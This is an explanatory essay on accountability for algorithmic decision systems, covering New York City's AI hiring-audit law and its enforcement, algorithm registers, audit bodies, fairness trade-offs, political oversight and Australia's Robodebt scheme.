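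An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest rate:

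Impact ratio for women = 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group and deserves a closer look. The ratio for women here is exactly 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. If the tool advanced only 20 women, the ratio would be 0.4, and this law would still allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would apply.

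The ratio compares selection rates and doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked 50 men and 50 women at random would score a perfect 1 while turning away about half of the best applicants.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, or middle, score. Employers may set a much higher cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. If the employer interviews only the top ten and nine of them are men, the published ratio would be 1, even though men would be nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

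### Employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and face different requirements. If one counts the software's score for 40% of the decision and two interviews for 30% each, it needs an audit. If the other counts the score for 30% and the interviews for 35% each, it doesn't. The same algorithm would score someone who applied to both, but the law would protect her at only one. She couldn't tell which one, because the weights are internal.

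Wright and colleagues tested how much an applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

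The employers with no report may not have broken the law. An employer might use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, have sent notices by email, or have ignored the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for shops or warehouses.

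*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the employers' discretion as "unfettered". Employers have a good reason to use it, because an audit with a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

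From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to notify people about AI tools used in employment decisions but won't need a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, but they don't have to publish the results, so applicants may never see them.

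Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them only for jobs in New York. Applicants for those jobs may or may not be better off, since human recruiters can also be biased and no law makes employers publish audits of them.

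### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six with two members from the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for every public audit up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Although the law requires an annual audit, the researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a report for the following year.

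In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios, so they can't be compared directly. Reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

The audits were also missing a lot of data. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *x* people are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between

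selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

Suppose another 50 people applied for the job above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, but the published figure would be 0.8.

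Across the audits that disclosed how many people's group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate, but both make it hard to be confident that a published ratio of 0.85 means the true ratio is above 0.8.

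An employer may also publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the rules let auditors pool results from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide differences that matter to applicants, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
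| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1 |

Both employers fall well below four-fifths, yet both could publish a ratio of 1. The same can happen across different jobs at one company. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its worked example appears to merge all data across positions and even employers.

Where real data are scarce, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some cases they generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those audits couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

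Auditors have noticed these problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe their experience at Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law. They list data reliability, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered among the law's weaknesses. For example, the required audit does not cover age or disability. An auditor could test for more than the law requires, but the client would have to pay for it.

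### Who pays the auditor, and who owns the model

Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent, meaning they have no financial stake in the employer or the software company. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for unfavorable findings may lose clients.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the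 factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It also concerned a quantity that a second inspector can remeasure and compare with a known legal limit. A city could fairly easily copy the payment system for bias audits, but rechecking those audits would be harder because different auditors may legitimately use different data.

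Independence doesn't guarantee access either. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the software company's systems and training data. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. An auditor can therefore calculate that a tool selects too few women but be unable to find out why. The housing claimant would face the same problem if the benefits agency's contract kept the model secret from the agency's own auditors.

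### The Comptroller checks the city's work

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who runs the state's audit office, published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement ineffective.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results. If all 17 were real, DCWP missed nearly all of them, even though the documents were public.

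DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical advice from the city's technology office, but it used neither when it made these decisions. In terms of the six tests of feasibility, the agency could have obtained the understanding it lacked, so a shortage of expertise in the city doesn't explain the result.

The review also looked only at companies that had published something. DCWP relied on lists by Cornell researchers and the ACLU for the 32 names, and a company that ignored the law completely would not have been on either list.

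For everyone else, the city relied on complaints, and it had received only two about such tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings agrees with theirs.

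The faulty hotline can explain only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If real callers succeeded as often as the test callers, two complaints would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. A more likely reason is that applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them, so they have nothing to report.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives two will have little evidence of how common violations are. The second is more serious, because inspectors who spend time on bias audits have less time for unpaid wages or illegal fees, where the victims and amounts are much easier to identify.

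### What the city did next

Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also refused to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found, although it might look into some.

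The Comptroller could not overrule these refusals. The audit office could read DCWP's files, test its hotline and repeat its reviews, but it could only make recommendations. None of the 17 possible violations led automatically to a fine, and rejected applicants gained no right to a new decision.

It is also unclear how far DCWP can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues read Local Law 144 as giving the agency no power to start investigations or demand evidence on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller thought it could enforce the law proactively. DCWP could at least read public documents, as it had for the 32 companies. Companies that publish nothing are harder to check, because the agency would need their internal records to learn whether the law applies.

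In January 2026, a month after the audit, the city got a new mayor and DCWP a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the national regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). DCWP quickly became more active. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists a lawsuit against a food delivery company, a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms, and a judgment against an employment agency for $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution. In one week of February, DCWP (2026) carried out inspections across the city and sent notices to more than 270 employment agencies.

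None of the cases on Gibson Dunn's list, which runs to April, concerned AI hiring tools, but they show that the same agency can search a whole industry for violations when it wants to. Its restraint over bias audits therefore partly reflected its priorities, as the idea of forum drift would suggest. Its resources were also growing, so the comparison with earlier years isn't entirely fair.

The agency has since given AI higher priority. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. At a City Council hearing in October, witnesses from technology companies, unions and AI laboratories discussed how the city should regulate AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November the agency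 had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them, so the threat of enforcement may already be having some effect.

### Inventories and self-reporting

An audit office can't examine a model it doesn't know exists. Governments have therefore started inventories, often called algorithm registers, of the systems their agencies use. A register entry could be the housing claimant's first sign that software had calculated her payment.

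In 2026 the Comptroller also followed up on its 2023 audit of New York City's own use of AI. As of April, the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. But it still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal process for complaints from the public. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

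The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have become more open, or they may just have been using more software. A self-reported count doesn't show which, and an agency that is unsure whether its spreadsheet is an "algorithm" can leave it out, much as an employer can decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply.

A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the risks of city tools and handle complaints about them. The law required the city to create it by June 2026. In August City Hall reported that the budget included six posts but had announced nothing more about the office's work. With six people, the office could examine a few important systems closely or briefly review the paperwork for many.

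The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further by testing individual algorithms. It has a legal right to information from central government. In 2021 it published a framework of questions about governance, data, privacy and security, so agencies knew the standard in advance. It applied this framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself whether a supplier's algorithm judged passport photos correctly.

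The auditors examined the systems themselves instead of relying on a summary that an agency had paid for, and they published the result for each system by name. But they covered only nine systems. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found 433 AI systems at 70 organisations across the Dutch central government, and only 5% of them appeared in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

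That later study was an inventory based on what the organisations told the court, so it covered far more systems in much less depth. It did not retest the six algorithms that had failed. Like the Comptroller, the court can't fine an agency or switch off a system, and it relies on ministers and parliament to act on its reports.

### Regulators that can demand answers

Regulators can often compel companies to answer, which matters when a private developer holds most of the information. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people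 at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

A company can decline a hired auditor's request for an internal incident report, but if it refuses a lawful demand from the FTC, the agency can go to court. Testimony also lets investigators ask an executive why the company made a choice and compare the answer with its records. The FTC was using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it didn't need a new AI law.

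The FTC can investigate whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, but it doesn't hear appeals from people who think a model misjudged their application. A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant expense and changes to how it designs its models.

Such power also needs limits, because a regulator could use broad demands to punish a company it dislikes, and sensitive documents might leak. Companies can challenge excessive demands in court, which protects them but may delay an investigation by months. How active a regulator is also depends on who runs it, as DCWP's change of pace in 2026 shows.

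### Boards that can only advise

Axon, an American company that sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts in technology, policing and civil rights. The board could only advise. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed.

In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Axon paused the project amid criticism.

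The board influenced the company in both cases, but in different ways. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice, perhaps because it had little to lose by giving up face recognition. In 2022 the company went ahead against the board's advice, and the members could then only embarrass it by resigning. They could do that only once, and afterwards most of the board members who knew the company's plans were gone.

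Such boards are most useful before a company launches a product, when changing it is still cheap. They are poorly suited to holding decision-makers to account for someone with a housing claim, because she has no right to bring her case to them. Even a public watchdog with legal powers can rely too heavily on the body it is examining, as Australia's Ombudsman did over Robodebt.

### What expertise can't settle

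Suppose an auditor has full access, a secure income and a regulator behind her. She may still be unable to say whether a hiring tool is fair, because reasonable measures of fairness can contradict one another. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and everyone agrees on who is qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
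| People the tool selects | 500 | 300 |
| Selected people who are qualified | 400 | 240 |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified people whom the tool selects | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people whom the tool selects | 20% | 9% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.6 |

An auditor who checks whether qualified people have the same chance in both groups would approve the tool, but one who applies the four-fifths rule would object because 0.6 is well below 0.8. An unqualified applicant is also more than twice as likely to be selected in group A as in group B.

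Better software would not remove the conflict. A tool that never made a mistake would select the 500 qualified people in group A and the 300 in group B, so the impact ratio would still be 0.6. To reach 0.8, the employer could select 400 people from group B, but at least 100 of them would be unqualified. It could instead select only 375 people from group A, but then at least 125 qualified people in that group would miss out.

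Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved more general versions of this conflict. If the share of qualified people differs between groups and the tool makes mistakes, it can't in general be equally reliable for both groups and make each kind of error equally often in both. This conflict was central to the dispute about COMPAS, in which both sides could be right about the numbers. ProPublica objected that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been rated high-risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. The company answered that a given score meant roughly the same for black and white defendants.

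Even the row of qualified applicants depends on someone's judgement of who is qualified. An auditor might count applicants as qualified if past managers rated similar employees highly, but those managers may have been biased. She might then report that the tool is accurate when it has only learned to reproduce their opinions.

An expert can calculate the effects of each option and leave someone else to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, a decision some people would not trust a computer scientist to make. For the hiring tool, she could show how many qualified people from each group would miss out on a job under three different settings. For the housing model, she could show how many fewer people would be underpaid if the agency accepted a certain number of overpayments. Busuioc points out that people can argue about a value choice only if they know someone made it. This is a strong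 reason to want auditors, even if the auditors' own views of fairness should carry no extra weight.

This division of work is less clear in practice, because the auditor decides which options the table includes. If she leaves out disability, as most bias audits in New York do, nobody will debate it. A legislature or citizens' assembly could reduce the problem by choosing the measures itself after hearing from experts who disagree.

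Someone also has to decide whether the published figures are acceptable. New York's lawmakers chose a measure, the impact ratio, but set no minimum for it, and they left employers to decide whether the law covered them. An employer can therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using its hiring tool without having to explain to DCWP why that ratio is acceptable.

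## Can elected politicians enforce accountability?

New York's City Council could close that gap by writing a minimum impact ratio into Local Law 144, which no auditor or regulator can do. Politicians can also cut an agency's budget or forbid it to use a model. But few of them have technical training, and some will have voted for the system they have to judge.

The table lists their tools, starting with the weakest.

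| Tool | What it needs to work on an AI system | What it could do about the 410 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and hearings | A precise question, and someone who can spot an evasive answer | Get the minister to disclose how many people the model underpays |
| Conditions on money or contracts | Terms that the agency sets before it signs, and someone to check them | Oblige the software company to allow outside tests |
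| Inquiry with power to summon | Records of which version of the model produced each decision | Establish who knew about the fault, and when |
| Ban or new law | A definition that covers the system, and someone to enforce it | Stop the model, or require back payments |
| Dismissal | A person whom parliament or voters consider responsible | Remove the minister, with the payment still at 410 |

Ministers tend to answer general questions in general terms. In November 2025 a British MP asked about explaining AI decisions to citizens when the models are proprietary. Ian Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, replied for the government that suppliers must provide enough information for its public records of algorithms, with exemptions for commercially sensitive details. A more specific question, such as how many housing claimants with a one-off payment won an appeal last year, would get either a number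 or an admission that nobody had counted. MPs can also write to an agency about a single constituent. That may be the quickest political way to recover the missing 150 euros, but it doesn't change the model.

Contract terms are hard to add later. For *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 civil servants in Amsterdam who work with AI. The civil servants explained that the city's contracts typically last three years, so if the city realises in the first year that it needs more transparency from a supplier, it has to wait for the next tender. Purchasing managers also sometimes forget to set conditions on technology because they think of themselves as buying a service.

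An inquiry that can summon witnesses and demand documents can overcome a refusal to answer, but it can't recover records that nobody kept. If the software company has retrained the housing model since the decision on the claimant's case and deleted the old version, investigators can't rerun her claim on the version that was used. To prevent this, politicians would have had to require record-keeping years earlier.

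Changing the law doesn't by itself change the software. Amsterdam civil servants pointed out that a newly elected government updates the city's policies, but the city has no routine for updating the code that carries out the old ones. Dismissing politicians is an even less precise remedy. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, but the resignation did not itself compensate the people accused.

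### Do politicians know enough?

Amsterdam uses camera cars to photograph number plates and fine drivers who haven't paid for parking. Alfrink and colleagues showed civil servants a video of an imaginary camera car whose mistakes residents could dispute, and asked what obstacles such a system would face. Several said that whether to use AI, and how exactly it carries out a policy, should be political decisions, and that debate in the city council would make the city more accountable.

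They also cautioned that the alderpersons, who sit on the city's executive and commission the systems, answer to residents but often lack the knowledge to debate the systems properly with the council. The people who build the systems have that knowledge but don't answer to residents, especially if they work for an outside company.

These were the views of civil servants in one city, not of councillors, and people who work with AI may overestimate how much technical knowledge a political debate requires. A councillor can ask how many drivers win their appeals without understanding how software reads a number plate. One of the civil servants had helped design a system for assessing benefit applications, which an advisory council opposed. The civil servant felt that the council had not fully understood the design, but it may have understood it well enough and disliked it.

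Legislators do respond when offered information. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and those sent to a control group gave only background about the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on links, or registered for or attended a webinar. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story than in the control group. They concluded that stories worked just as well as expert information.

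Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators of both parties were as interested in stories about ethical harms as in those about economic competition. One story described Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. Legislative offices engaged more if their state had not yet passed AI laws, but also if their legislature was well resourced. Legislatures that meet for only a month a year, as some American states' do, may need the most help and be the hardest to reach.

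A click doesn't show that anybody learned anything, and in many offices a staff member may have opened the email. The experiment is better evidence about what attracts a legislator's attention than about whether the legislator could then question an agency. It also predates ChatGPT, when far fewer legislators had a reason to think about AI.

*How new issues become polarized*, a newer study of state legislators, examines how an issue comes to divide the parties, using a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Party conflict could give legislators more reason to investigate the other party's AI systems, but it wouldn't improve their ability to do so.

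Elected politicians can use other people's expertise to question officials about AI. When the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee did so in January 2025, the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) attended and the members had the NAO's report to work from. A committee with this support doesn't need to employ data scientists, though it may notice only the problems that the auditors chose to examine.

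### Do voters blame politicians for an algorithm's mistakes?

Some legal scholars fear that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. If voters blame a minister less when software makes the mistake, the minister has less reason to look for mistakes and more reason to buy the software.

American researchers tested this fear with a story about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. About 2,800 people each read one version and rated how much the judge was to blame.

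The algorithm's advice didn't protect the judge from blame, which was higher by 9% of the scale when the judge had followed its advice to grant probation, and by about 6% when the judge had rejected its advice to imprison the driver. The effects were small, with Cohen's d ranging from 0.16 to 0.28 for the various kinds of advice. Advice from a probation officer made about as much difference as advice from an algorithm, and neither changed how likely people were to vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,400 people, the effects were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Many participants seem to have felt that a judge who follows an algorithm is neglecting the duty to think.

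*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in the Netherlands, where 2,483 survey respondents held a public body no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. In China, however, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2024) found that 1,098 participants blamed the government less for an administrative error if AI had made or assisted the decision. In an experiment that measured blame by punishment, people who had delegated a task that then went wrong were also punished less if they had delegated it to a machine rather than to another person.

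The results may differ partly because readers of the American story could blame a named decision-maker who had a personal duty to decide, while the Chinese participants judged a government as a whole. The countries also differed, as did the failures, which were a death, discrimination and an administrative error. No experiment varied all of these factors at once, so it isn't clear which ones matter.

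Two further findings suggest how a politician might escape blame. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that people held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when the algorithm came from outside. A minister worried about blame therefore has a reason to buy the housing model from a company, even though this makes the model harder to inspect. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020) tested 1,105 American adults with scenarios that did not involve AI. When people could identify an administrator who had handled the matter, they shifted blame away from the incumbent politician and became more willing to vote for him or her.

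The probation officer's advice had not helped the judge, but the judge had made the decision personally. A minister never sees the housing claim, whereas the official who confirmed the 410 euros saw it and is named on the letter. Human review, which many people regard as a safeguard for claimants, could therefore also protect ministers from blame.

### Bans on facial recognition

Politicians can act without finding out who made a mistake, or even whether anyone did. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. This was before the public learned, in June 2020, of Williams's arrest, the first widely reported US case of its kind. The city's legislators had not traced an error to a particular algorithm or officer, but they had evidence that such systems could make more mistakes with some groups of people.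 They also objected to mass surveillance even if the technology worked.

The ban was also relatively easy to impose, because San Francisco's police said they were not using facial recognition at the time. It would be much harder to ban a benefits model that 100,000 people relied on for next month's payment.

Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans on facial recognition in 2020. Portland also stopped private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Both bans were still in force in 2025. San Francisco also kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters weakened the wider controls on police surveillance by letting the police try new technology with less approval from elected officials.

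Elsewhere politicians changed their minds. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, its council allowed police to use it to investigate violent offences. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using it without the state legislature's approval. A year later the state allowed it for certain purposes if the software scored at least 98% for correct matches in a federal test, though a high score in a laboratory doesn't guarantee accurate matches from a blurry shop-camera picture.

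Bans also need someone to enforce them. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had got around local bans by asking neighbouring police forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, although the council's rules did not allow such general surveillance. The council could change the law quickly, but it was journalists who discovered that the police were not following it.

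### A British committee follows up

The Public Accounts Committee examines how the British government spends public money. Its inquiry into AI built on a March 2024 report by the National Audit Office (NAO). In the NAO's survey, only eight of 32 public bodies said they always or usually complied with the government's standard for publishing records of their algorithms, and seven records existed at the time, according to Computer Weekly.

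At a hearing in January 2025, the Public Accounts Committee asked senior officials 58 questions about AI across government. Two months later, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), it criticised the government for publishing only 33 records and for leaving 21 of its 72 riskiest old computer systems without money for repairs. About half of the jobs advertised in the civil service's 2024 digital and data campaigns had gone unfilled. The number of records had risen from seven to 33 before the committee's report, so the NAO may deserve more of the credit.

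The government accepted the recommendations but repeatedly postponed them. Emran Mian, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave new dates in May 2026, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises:

| What the committee wanted | Original target | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost, and what it costs not to repair them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
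| Track the money for repairs | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Complete |
| Set out how government will buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Consider annual progress reports, and digital experts in senior posts | June 2026 | December 2026 |

PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that the date for tracking repair money had already moved once, from January to May 2026. The delay is awkward because the tracking is meant to stop departments from spending the money on something else. Mian attributed the new dates to reorganisations and the time it took to find staff.

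In June the committee's chair wrote to the department again (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). The department's reply concerned the skills gap, the one item it had marked as complete. Mian (2026) set out a target of doubling digital staff to 10% of the civil service by 2030, but conceded that the department had no clear forecasts of the demand for AI skills, which it might never have had to admit without the second letter.

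According to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a separate parliamentary committee on science and technology found in June 2026 that the government, which spends £26 billion a year on digital technology, still lacked a detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms. The Public Accounts Committee had asked for a similar plan 15 months earlier.

Persistent questioning thus produced written explanations and revised deadlines much faster than it produced changes. The recommendations concerned money, skills, procurement and transparency, so even if the department had met every deadline, nobody would have checked whether a particular model underpaid people. The committee wanted AI to be safe and ethical, but it also wanted the industry to have a government "on its side", and much of its criticism was that officials were adopting AI too slowly.

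### Judging a system they approved

The politicians with the power to stop the housing model may be the ones who introduced it. To stop it, a minister who promised savings would have to admit that some of them came from underpaying people. Legislators from the governing party would have to embarrass their own minister, who may have a say in their promotion. Repayments would also come out of a budget they had voted for. A court or an audit office has much less to lose by finding a fault.

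A common reply is that opposition parties have the opposite incentive, and many parliaments give them ways to act on it. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. In the UK, an opposition MP traditionally chairs the Public Accounts Committee, currently the Conservative Geoffrey Clifton-Brown.

An opposition chair is only a limited check on the government. Nine of the committee's 16 members at the time of its AI report belonged to the governing Labour Party, so the chair could not have issued harsh findings without some of their votes. The Conservatives had also been in power when the NAO published the report behind the inquiry, so Clifton-Brown was partly examining his own party's record. AI systems often outlast the governments that buy them, and after a change of power both sides may have a reason to avoid discussing them.

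Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a more serious version of this problem. If both parties in a two-party system support surveilling a minority, that minority has no real choice even if elections are free. Housing claimants would be in a similar position if both main parties had promised to use software to cut the cost of benefits.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons therefore wants an authority independent of the executive to supervise how the state uses AI. The idea comes from the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government. A permanent body could act without waiting for a scandal and examine a system that every party supported. But politicians would still write its powers into law and vote on its budget, so they could weaken it if it embarrassed them.

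Independent inquiries have a similar weakness. A judge who leads one has no seat to defend and may be able to summon ministers from both parties, but the government normally decides whether to hold an inquiry, who runs it and what it may examine. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt began only after a change of government. A housing claimant whose payment is wrong today might have to wait for an election before anyone who can summon witnesses examines the model.

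## What happened when many account holders faced the same system?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which overlapped in time with Robodebt, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded years of benefits back. Tribunals, ombudsmen, parliaments and courts examined both systems, so we can compare when each acted, what it found and whether anything changed.

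### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian jobseekers and students report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office held employers' reports that often covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt divided a person's yearly earnings by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income they had reported, the system inferred that they had hidden earnings and invited them to prove otherwise.

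Suppose a student earns 1,600 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 200 dollars a fortnight.

Yearly earnings = 13 × 1,600 = 20,800

Average = 20,800 ÷ 26 = 800 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment = (800 − 200) × 0.5 = 300 a fortnight

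Debt = 13 × 300 = 3,900

She owes nothing, but the system would bill her 3,900 dollars, and the scheme's 10% recovery fee could raise that to 4,290. (The earnings and the benefit rule are invented.) Averaging is accurate only for someone whose income never changes, and many people on benefits have casual or part-time jobs. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, compares it to calculating one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26.

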